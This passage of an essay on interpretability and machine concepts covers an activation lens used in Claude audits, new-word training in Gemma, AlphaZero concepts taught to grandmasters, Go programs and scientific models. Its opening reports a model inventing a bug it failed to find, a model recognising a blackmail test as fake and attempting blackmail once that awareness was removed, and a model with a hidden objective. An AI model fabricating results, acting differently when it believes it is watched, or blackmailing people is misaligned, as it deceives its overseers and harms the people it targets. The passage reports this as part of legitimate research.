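In audits, the lens has also revealed things that the model did not write. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and invented one, the lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" as it began to describe the addition. In a version of the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in Sonnet 4.5's reading of the scenario. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

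This is stronger evidence than the NLA's descriptions of suspicion, because removing the words changed what the model did. It still doesn't show that the model held a belief in any richer sense. In most runs, the model refused to blackmail anyone even without those words.

The researchers also examined a model with the same hidden objective as the one in the NLA audit. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem, but never in a normal version of the model. But the researchers already knew the objective when they counted these words. An auditor who did not know it would have had to pick them out of a list that also contained "assistant" and "chat".

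The lens can list only single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The list doesn't show how its words are related. In roughly the first third of the layers the results are mostly noise, and even in later layers some lists make no sense to the researchers. They do not know whether these lists reflect errors, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they have failed to recognize.

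The published experiments used Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with some repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers the lens for open models, so outside researchers can test whether the results hold for those models.

### Teaching a model a new word

NLAs and the lens rely on words that already exist. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that people need new words for machine concepts, proposed a way of adding them. A model turns each word it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a word to the vocabulary and use it in ordinary requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They train the word's embedding on answers that show the concept and answers that don't. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

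In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. They taught it a new word for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 training examples per word. They then asked the model what each word meant, a step they call self-verbalization. To check an answer, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect.

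The researchers measured each effect by how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. For instance, the model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for a new word meaning "single-sentence answer" averaged 1.2. The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the new word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, which closes (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap.

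| Concept | New word | Model's longer description | Best synonym in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well except for long answers. Another model compiled longer descriptions from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, and these often worked about as well as the words themselves. But a description can have the right effect without the right meaning. The one for "wrong answers" was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, which produces wrong answers but isn't what "wrong" means.

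"Lack" is what the researchers call a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on a model. It also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Google built both models, so similar training may explain the shared association. The example suggests that a model can group words in ways people would not expect, though the concept behind this grouping, brevity, is familiar.

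The researchers also taught Gemma a word for a concept that came closer to being a machine's own. It describes answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this condition, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Many of these answers were short, but the researchers found that shortening alone did not explain the word's effect. Since they changed nothing else in the model, Gemma must already have been able to produce such answers. People can define this concept exactly, in terms of Gemini's probabilities, but would struggle to recognize an example by reading it. The experiment doesn't show that Gemma had a single unit for the concept before the training.

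### What the words leave out

Much of an activation may have no words because it is routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder features outside the J-space were mostly low-level ones, such as those for grammar. The model stays fluent without its J-space, which also fits this explanation, as does the character count Claude uses to decide where to end a line. When the model was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number words did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer. People already have a concept for this quantity, and the model can put it into words when a task requires it.

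The methods also miss ordinary concepts. The language of a passage is a familiar concept, but the model kept writing Spanish after the researchers replaced "Spanish" in its J-space. They also found that more than 90% of the variance in a typical representation of a nameable concept lies outside the J-space. Most of what the lens leaves out could therefore belong to concepts that people could name from other evidence. Some of what NLAs leave out may reflect too little training, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the fraction of variance explained kept rising during training. Gemma's word for frequent use of "like" shows that a model can follow a pattern closely but describe it badly, even when any reader could describe it in a sentence.

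The evidence for model-native concepts is weaker. The lists that make no sense could be signs of such concepts, or just noise. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", and mention hidden triggers for bad behaviour that a model might be unable to report. But a person might have planted the trigger and be able to describe it. These experiments mostly measure what a model cannot put into words, which is different from what people cannot put into words.

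The existing results fit a mixture of bookkeeping and missed concepts, but they can't rule out model-native concepts. A method that produces only existing words can't reveal a concept those words don't describe, so the concept would end up in the unexplained part of the activation, along with noise and missed concepts. To look for one, researchers could subtract an NLA's reconstruction from each activation and search the remainder for patterns that recur in new texts and whose removal changes the model's output. They would then have to try describing each pattern in other ways, including with formulas, before concluding that people have no concept for it.

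## Teaching model concepts to human experts

People can learn a concept without having a word for it. Chess coaches, for example, teach a theme by having students solve sets of puzzles that share it. If people can learn a distinction from a model this way and apply it to new cases, the concept was new to them but something they could understand. Researchers have looked for this kind of learning in chess grandmasters, professional Go players and eye doctors.

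### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for concepts in M−H, the part of Kim's diagram that contains knowledge that machines have and people don't. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the journal version of their 2023 paper.

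AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the preference. The preferred line might make the pieces more active or avoid losing a piece. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that could represent such a concept.

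1. Record the activation z⁺ₜ after each move t of the preferred line, and the activation z⁻ₜ after each move of a worse line. Skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.
2. Find the smallest v that scores the preferred line at least as high at every move:

   minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. If the preferred line avoids something, reverse the inequality.
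3. Add the same constraints for worse lines that branch off a move or two later, so that fewer directions fit by accident.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and subtracting the worse line's activation from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, 1) after the first move and (2, 1, −1) after the second. A v of all zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice the preferred line must score higher by some margin, say 1. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a margin of exactly 1 after both moves. It gives no weight to the second and third numbers because the first is enough. Minimizing the size of v therefore tends to produce a direction that uses few neurons.

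Many directions found this way represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tested whether they could teach each concept to a student network. The student was a version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, 50 passes through a small set of positions raised the student to a level that AlphaZero had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach by self-play. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

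The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. At one late layer, the activations from human games filled 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games filled 8,269. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's v from the k most important directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

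They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

The novelty filter measures what happens in games, not what grandmasters know. A player could understand an idea but rarely reach a position that calls for it. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, so they would tend to fit those games better than human games. The grandmasters missed most of the moves on their first attempt, which is better evidence that the concepts were unfamiliar.

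In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in another chess model, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones, and they describe the deeper representations as alien. But low accuracy can also result from slightly wrong labels, which is why the first probes of Othello-GPT did badly.

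### A queen retreat and four grandmasters

In one of the positions that Schut and colleagues found, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn with the rook (Rxh5) and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero evaluates it as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

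They tested four of the world's best grandmasters, including former and current world champions, to see whether people could learn concepts like this one. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set.

1. The grandmaster tried to solve about four puzzles for each concept, without knowing which puzzles belonged together.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. There was no written explanation.
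3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues report that they marked a correct move as incorrect if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | After | Change in percentage points |
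|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.) Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The sample was only four people, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is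 still evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student networks were compared with students trained on random positions. A comparable control for people would have been to show other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts before giving them the same final puzzles. Without one, the grandmasters may have improved because they got used to this kind of puzzle or learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the obvious attacking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages could have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but argue that players at this level already do so routinely.

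### What the grandmasters could explain

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. The solution to one puzzle is the quiet queen move Qd2. One grandmaster explained that it stops a knight from reaching a strong square, protects a pawn, and puts the queen on a better square for later advancing a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called that advance "not natural". The same player's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

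Another puzzle for the same concept combines familiar ideas in a new way. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a normal developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the king's position. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, trading nine points for six by the usual count. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but would otherwise lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but players do not usually provoke a weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice with a long-term purpose.

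Nobody has stated exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues say the common element may not be obvious, and they tried to clarify it by measuring how the concept relates to labelled concepts. They found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters' comments explain individual plans but not the concept that connects them. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the magazine also found it difficult to judge how complete the players' understanding was.

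### Go before and after superhuman programs

Go players provide far more data than four grandmasters can, though under less controlled conditions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later program, reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, a person at 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Players have had free access to superhuman programs since 2017 and now use them to study and to review their games.

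*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose substantially after 2016 and 2017.

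The players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. For every game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence differ from all earlier games in their data. Before the superhuman programs, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they scored only 0.09 points lower, because novel moves had improved by about 1.11 points and the others by 0.60.

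Players might have improved by memorizing the program's moves without learning any concept, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. The improvement was similar when they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's first choice. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have diverged from every earlier sequence of moves by move 21. It rose even in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations.

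These tests show that players did more than copy whole sequences, but they may still have memorized smaller patterns. Much of Go takes place in one corner at a time, so a player can use a memorized corner pattern even when the board as a whole is new. A move that differs from the program's first choice could also be its second choice, which the player might have learned from the same screen.

The timing alone can't show that the programs caused the improvement, but other evidence supports that conclusion. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, whereas players with access did. The same review reports that quality of play began to rise when a free program appeared in early 2017 and levelled off less than two years later, about two percentage points higher. Younger players gained more.

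TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who regularly trains with these programs, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin and colleagues' data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. Two percentage points is a small change for a single move, but a player makes about 30 moves in the part of the game that Shin and colleagues studied, so small gains could add up.

The Go evidence is also less specific than the chess experiment, because it shows that people play better after studying with programs but doesn't identify any concept they learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have agreed with a program's choices much more often since 2017, and raises the possibility that people copy machine solutions and pass them on. The increased agreement may come partly from conceptual learning and partly from imitation.

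### When the stronger player is wrong

Shin and colleagues had to treat KataGo's judgment as the ground truth because no person plays well enough to check it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a serious gap in that judgment. A second program, trained to find KataGo's weaknesses, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

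In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program first lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs, and a strong human player learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

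A beginner can count the empty points around a ring, so the human concept is correct here. Someone who had learned KataGo's concept of such a ring would have learned a mistake. The error probably has little effect on Shin and colleagues' results, since large rings seldom form in the first 60 moves. But it shows that a learner cannot assume a concept is sound just because the model that has it usually wins. Go players could discover the error because the rules determine which stones are captured.

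The example also shows that a person can understand a model's concept without adopting it. The player who beat the programs could predict when they would misjudge a group, and he won because he judged it differently.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

In one medical case, doctors could check a network's answers but did not know how it reached them. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a network to predict the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network could also tell the patient's sex, which eye doctors did not know the photographs revealed. Given a random man's photograph and a random woman's, it would correctly tell which was which 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

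The researchers highlighted the areas that seemed to matter, such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This showed doctors where to look but not what to look for. *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning* (Korot et al., 2021) found that another network was less accurate when the eye had disease at the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. This suggests that the network used the fovea, but it doesn't show what the network detected there.

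In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize sex from retinal photographs, studied highlighted images from it, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine of the 14 showed a significant difference in a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up in another new set. On average, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, vessels that covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

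The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Beforehand, the doctors did no better than chance or than a group of non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better. Like the grandmasters, they had learned to do something their profession could not, and here the researchers could also say what they had taught. Doctors could already describe every feature, such as the length of a vessel, but they didn't know that these features differ between the sexes.

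This is good evidence that a network can lead people to new facts about eyes. It is weaker evidence that the doctors learned the network's concept, because the tests on new photographs measured the eyes and not the network. The network might depend mainly on something else, such as a detail of the fovea, which is not among the five features. Researchers could test this by editing the vessels in a photograph and checking whether the network's output changes.

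### Predicting a concept on new examples

Kim and colleagues propose a general test for cases like these. They treat a machine concept as a function f that gives a value c for each input x and, where relevant, each output y:

c = f(x, y)

To test how well a person understands a model's concept, researchers can have them study the concept and then guess its value on new examples. The value might be whether a certain neuron is active, whether the model would rate an answer as good, or whether a chess position is an example of "superhuman chess concept 23". The closer the guesses are to the model's values, the better the person understands the concept. When researchers can't obtain the model's values, they can use an end task instead, such as raising a chess player's rating.

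This test doesn't require the concept to have a name or a human counterpart. The ground truth comes from the model, so a person can fail even with an explanation that sounds convincing. The test also suits concepts like the one behind Qc1, which people may learn to recognize before they can define them.

The grandmasters took a slightly different test. They had to find AlphaZero's move, and every puzzle in the final stage illustrated one of the concepts they had just studied, so they never had to say which positions called for a concept. A player who had learned only to prefer quiet moves would do better on these puzzles but might play worse in ordinary games. Adding positions where the obvious attack is correct would distinguish that player from one who had learned the concept.

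A person can also score well without having learned the network's concept. Suppose a network judges the sex of 1,000 patients from their retinas and gets 900 right. Someone who had never seen a retina but had the patients' medical records could give the true sex every time, which would match the network's answer 900 times. The 100 errors are more informative, because a person who had learned the network's concept would predict many of them. The invented sentiment unit posed the same problem. If a concept is rare, appearing in only 5% of positions, for example, someone who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time.

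Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model uses the concept, because showing that requires an intervention. It also doesn't show that the concept is sound, as the rings in Go illustrate, or that the person could explain it to anyone else. The score covers only examples like the ones in the test, so a person might predict a network's answers for photographs from one hospital and fail with those from another.

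A low score is also ambiguous, because the teaching may have been poor. All 13 chess concepts had passed the test with a student network, but the grandmasters' scores rose for only eight. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept, so some of the other five may have failed by chance. The grandmasters also had limited time and could not ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it doesn't choose them, and Kim and colleagues imagine a language model that assesses what a player already knows and designs puzzles to suit. Until such methods have also failed, a low score doesn't show that people can't learn a concept.

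Teaching concepts this way may be harder outside games. The doctors had photographs of patients whose sex was on record, and the grandmasters had puzzles with solutions from a much stronger player. Newsroom America reports the magazine's point that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can win with a move that feels right, but scientists would probably want a method they could fully explain to their colleagues.

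## Scientific models whose features have no label

Scientists train models on proteins, genomes, blood samples and the movements of planets, and many features in these models match nothing on a list of known concepts. Researchers can still test such a feature by mutating a protein, collecting blood from new patients or, in mathematics, looking for a proof. The structure of the world then serves as the ground truth, so a feature can pass even if nobody has a word for it. However, most features that have passed so far turned out to represent something scientists already knew.

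### Protein features and gaps in a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain, much as other language models predict missing words. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of ESM-2, a small protein model, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked what parts of proteins do, such as binding a metal.

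Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and they covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts tested. At most 46 single neurons per layer matched a concept, and they covered at most 15 concepts. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs. Hundreds of the new features each responded to a single kind of amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The control separated trained from random networks more clearly than Heap and colleagues' scores did for text, probably because most Swiss-Prot concepts depend on more than one amino acid.

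The number of matches depends on the scoring rule. Simon and Zou scored each match by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activity that falls inside the concept, and recall is the share of the concept where the feature is active. One feature responds to only two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This rule is reasonable because the feature picks out every such region in the test. But the region's name then describes where the feature is active, and the feature may detect a smaller pattern that has no name.

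Swiss-Prot supplied labels for less than 20% of the features across the layers. A feature without a label may still match something biologists already know. One such feature responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a known shape that Swiss-Prot does not label. Such databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading collection of short functional patterns had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding them by experiment is slow.

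Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and predict how active each would be on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, and the correlation hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot annotations. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents have described all 16,384 features in a dictionary for ESMC, a newer protein model. When every feature has a description, researchers can no longer find unfamiliar features by looking for those without one.

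Some features revealed missing labels in Swiss-Prot. A feature for the Nudix box, a pattern found in certain enzymes, was strongly active in one protein that lacked this label in Swiss-Prot but has it in InterPro, another database. A second feature revealed a missing label for a type of region that cuts other proteins. Biologists already knew both concepts, and the features located them in additional proteins. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, raises the question of whether BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar proteins, would have found the same labels. If so, the features are correct, but biologists did not need them to find the labels. InterPro relies heavily on patterns in sequences, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a laboratory experiment.

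Laboratory evidence does exist for some labelled features. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses experiments in which scientists mutate a protein in many ways and measure how well each version works. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a labelled feature at more positions. The SAEs were not trained on these measurements, so this is good evidence that the features track something the protein needs.

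The same test would work for a feature without a name. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features that point to amino acids that may help small antibodies withstand heat, including some that nobody had studied for this purpose. A laboratory could test this by replacing those amino acids and heating the antibodies. A positive result would be a new fact about antibodies, expressed with the existing concept of a stabilizing amino acid.

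### A virus detector in a genome model

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, which led the project, to train an SAE on one of the model's layers. Feature 19,746 is active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, it is also active on short pieces of viral DNA that the bacterium keeps from past infections. Evo 2 learned to distinguish viral DNA without labels, but biologists already had the concept.

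*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was active at a low level throughout or in places with no prophage. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples and about 0.79 for the best conventional program. "Prophage" is therefore a fair description of the feature, but there are many exceptions that a few well-chosen genomes would not show.

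Lindsey and colleagues also looked for prophages missing from the published list. They found 305 unlisted regions on which at least two of the tested models agreed, and they checked each one for genes that viruses use.

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other kinds of mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 |

The 22 likely viruses are again new instances of a known concept. But this review could hardly have found a new concept, because if the models had grouped some regions by a real property that biologists have never described, those regions would have shown few recognizable viral genes and ranked near the bottom of the table.

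*From conservation scores to language models* warns that a feature that matches no known biology may be an undocumented pattern or may merely reflect a bias in the training data, such as the share of the letters G and C. Lindsey and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the letters of each sequence, which keeps their proportions but destroys their order. The models' scores on the shuffled sequences fell to between 0 and 0.13, so the models had relied mostly on letter order.

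A feature can also seem to fit a biological category by luck. The Evo 2 dictionary has 32,768 features, so if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming to fit a particular category, about 33 would. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) chose features from this dictionary and displayed them on the same data, so it calls them candidate associations. Testing the chosen features on new genomes would eliminate most of those that fit only by luck.

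### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including these fragments, and used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how researchers then investigated what the model relied on.

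The researchers expected Pleiades to base its diagnosis on methylation, chemical tags on DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both the methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, they trained an SAE and used gradients to estimate each feature's effect. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

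The researchers then built a simple classifier that anyone can inspect. They took seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that remained useful when they repeatedly resampled the data. They used data from 81 people to build the classifier and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They also built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from.

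| Classifier uses | Score in the separate study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5. Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude from 25 people that it is better than methylation.

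Goodfire calls DNA fragment lengths a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already use them to look for tumours, so the model led to a new use for a known concept. The SAE features were useful because the researchers could connect them to a measurement that other laboratories can make without Pleiades.

The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier might also have failed because a different laboratory collected the blood. A study that collected blood from people with each disease in the same way could distinguish the two explanations. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Prima Mente is now running studies that follow people over time.

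### Signals, shortcuts and artefacts

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict the disease for reasons unrelated to its biology. If fragments are shorter in the patients' samples, the disease may have changed how cells die and cut up their DNA, in which case the model has found a real signal. Alternatively, the patients may be older and fragments may get shorter with age. The model would then be using a shortcut, a property that goes along with the disease in this group but is not caused by it. Or the patients' blood may have sat longer in the laboratory, so that more fragments broke, which would make the difference an artefact of the measurement.

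| Reason for the difference | Compare people of the same age | Treat every blood sample the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: the disease | Difference remains | Difference remains |
| Shortcut: age | Difference disappears | Difference remains |
| Artefact: storage | Difference remains | Difference disappears |

The patients and healthy people in the main Alzheimer's group were well matched for age and sex, so age is unlikely to explain the result in that group. The researchers also converted each person's measurements to ranks to reduce differences between laboratory batches. But these checks only cover causes that someone has thought of.

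Data from other places help rule out the remaining hidden causes, which are less likely to recur there in the same form. But if Alzheimer's patients everywhere take the same drug and it shortens DNA fragments, every new dataset will show the same link between the disease and shorter fragments. Deliberately changing the suspected cause gives better evidence. Biologists can mutate a protein, but they can't give people Alzheimer's to test how it affects their DNA.

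In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which doctors cannot tell from an X-ray. On the scale used in the Alzheimer's study, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from other hospitals. None of the obvious cues the researchers tested explained these scores. Body-mass index alone gave only 0.55, and patients' diseases gave 0.61. The networks also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

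The ability carried over to other hospitals, so a quirk of one dataset cannot explain it. The networks' cue does predict recorded race, at least in these populations, but a network that diagnoses disease could use the same cue as a shortcut. For example, if doctors had missed more cases of a disease in one group, a network trained on their records could learn to miss them too.

The case also shows a weakness of the human-concept standard. A unit that tracked recorded race would match a familiar concept almost perfectly, so "race" would get a high score as its description. But as with the retinal photographs, nobody would know what the unit was responding to in the picture. There may be no single visual concept to find, because race is a social category and the networks could be adding up many faint differences.

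### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The Alzheimer's researchers assumed that a model that predicts well has learned something about the disease. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of assumption where the right answer is known. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems learned to predict each planet's next position, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance.

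In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted planetary orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the transformer had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

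They then repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Applied to the transformer's predictions for five samples of simulated galaxies, the program found five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force could never be twice the weakest. Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance from the sun cuts the force to a quarter. The search program recovered Newton's law for every sample from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the program could find the law when it was there.

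The data may explain part of the failure. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions contains little information about that mass, although the force depends on it. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions.

The formulas summarize the model's predictions after further training, and need not correspond to anything inside it. Vafa and colleagues chose to study how a model learns new tasks instead of looking for units. They gave each model many small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the underlying state, such as the arrangement of an Othello board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards.

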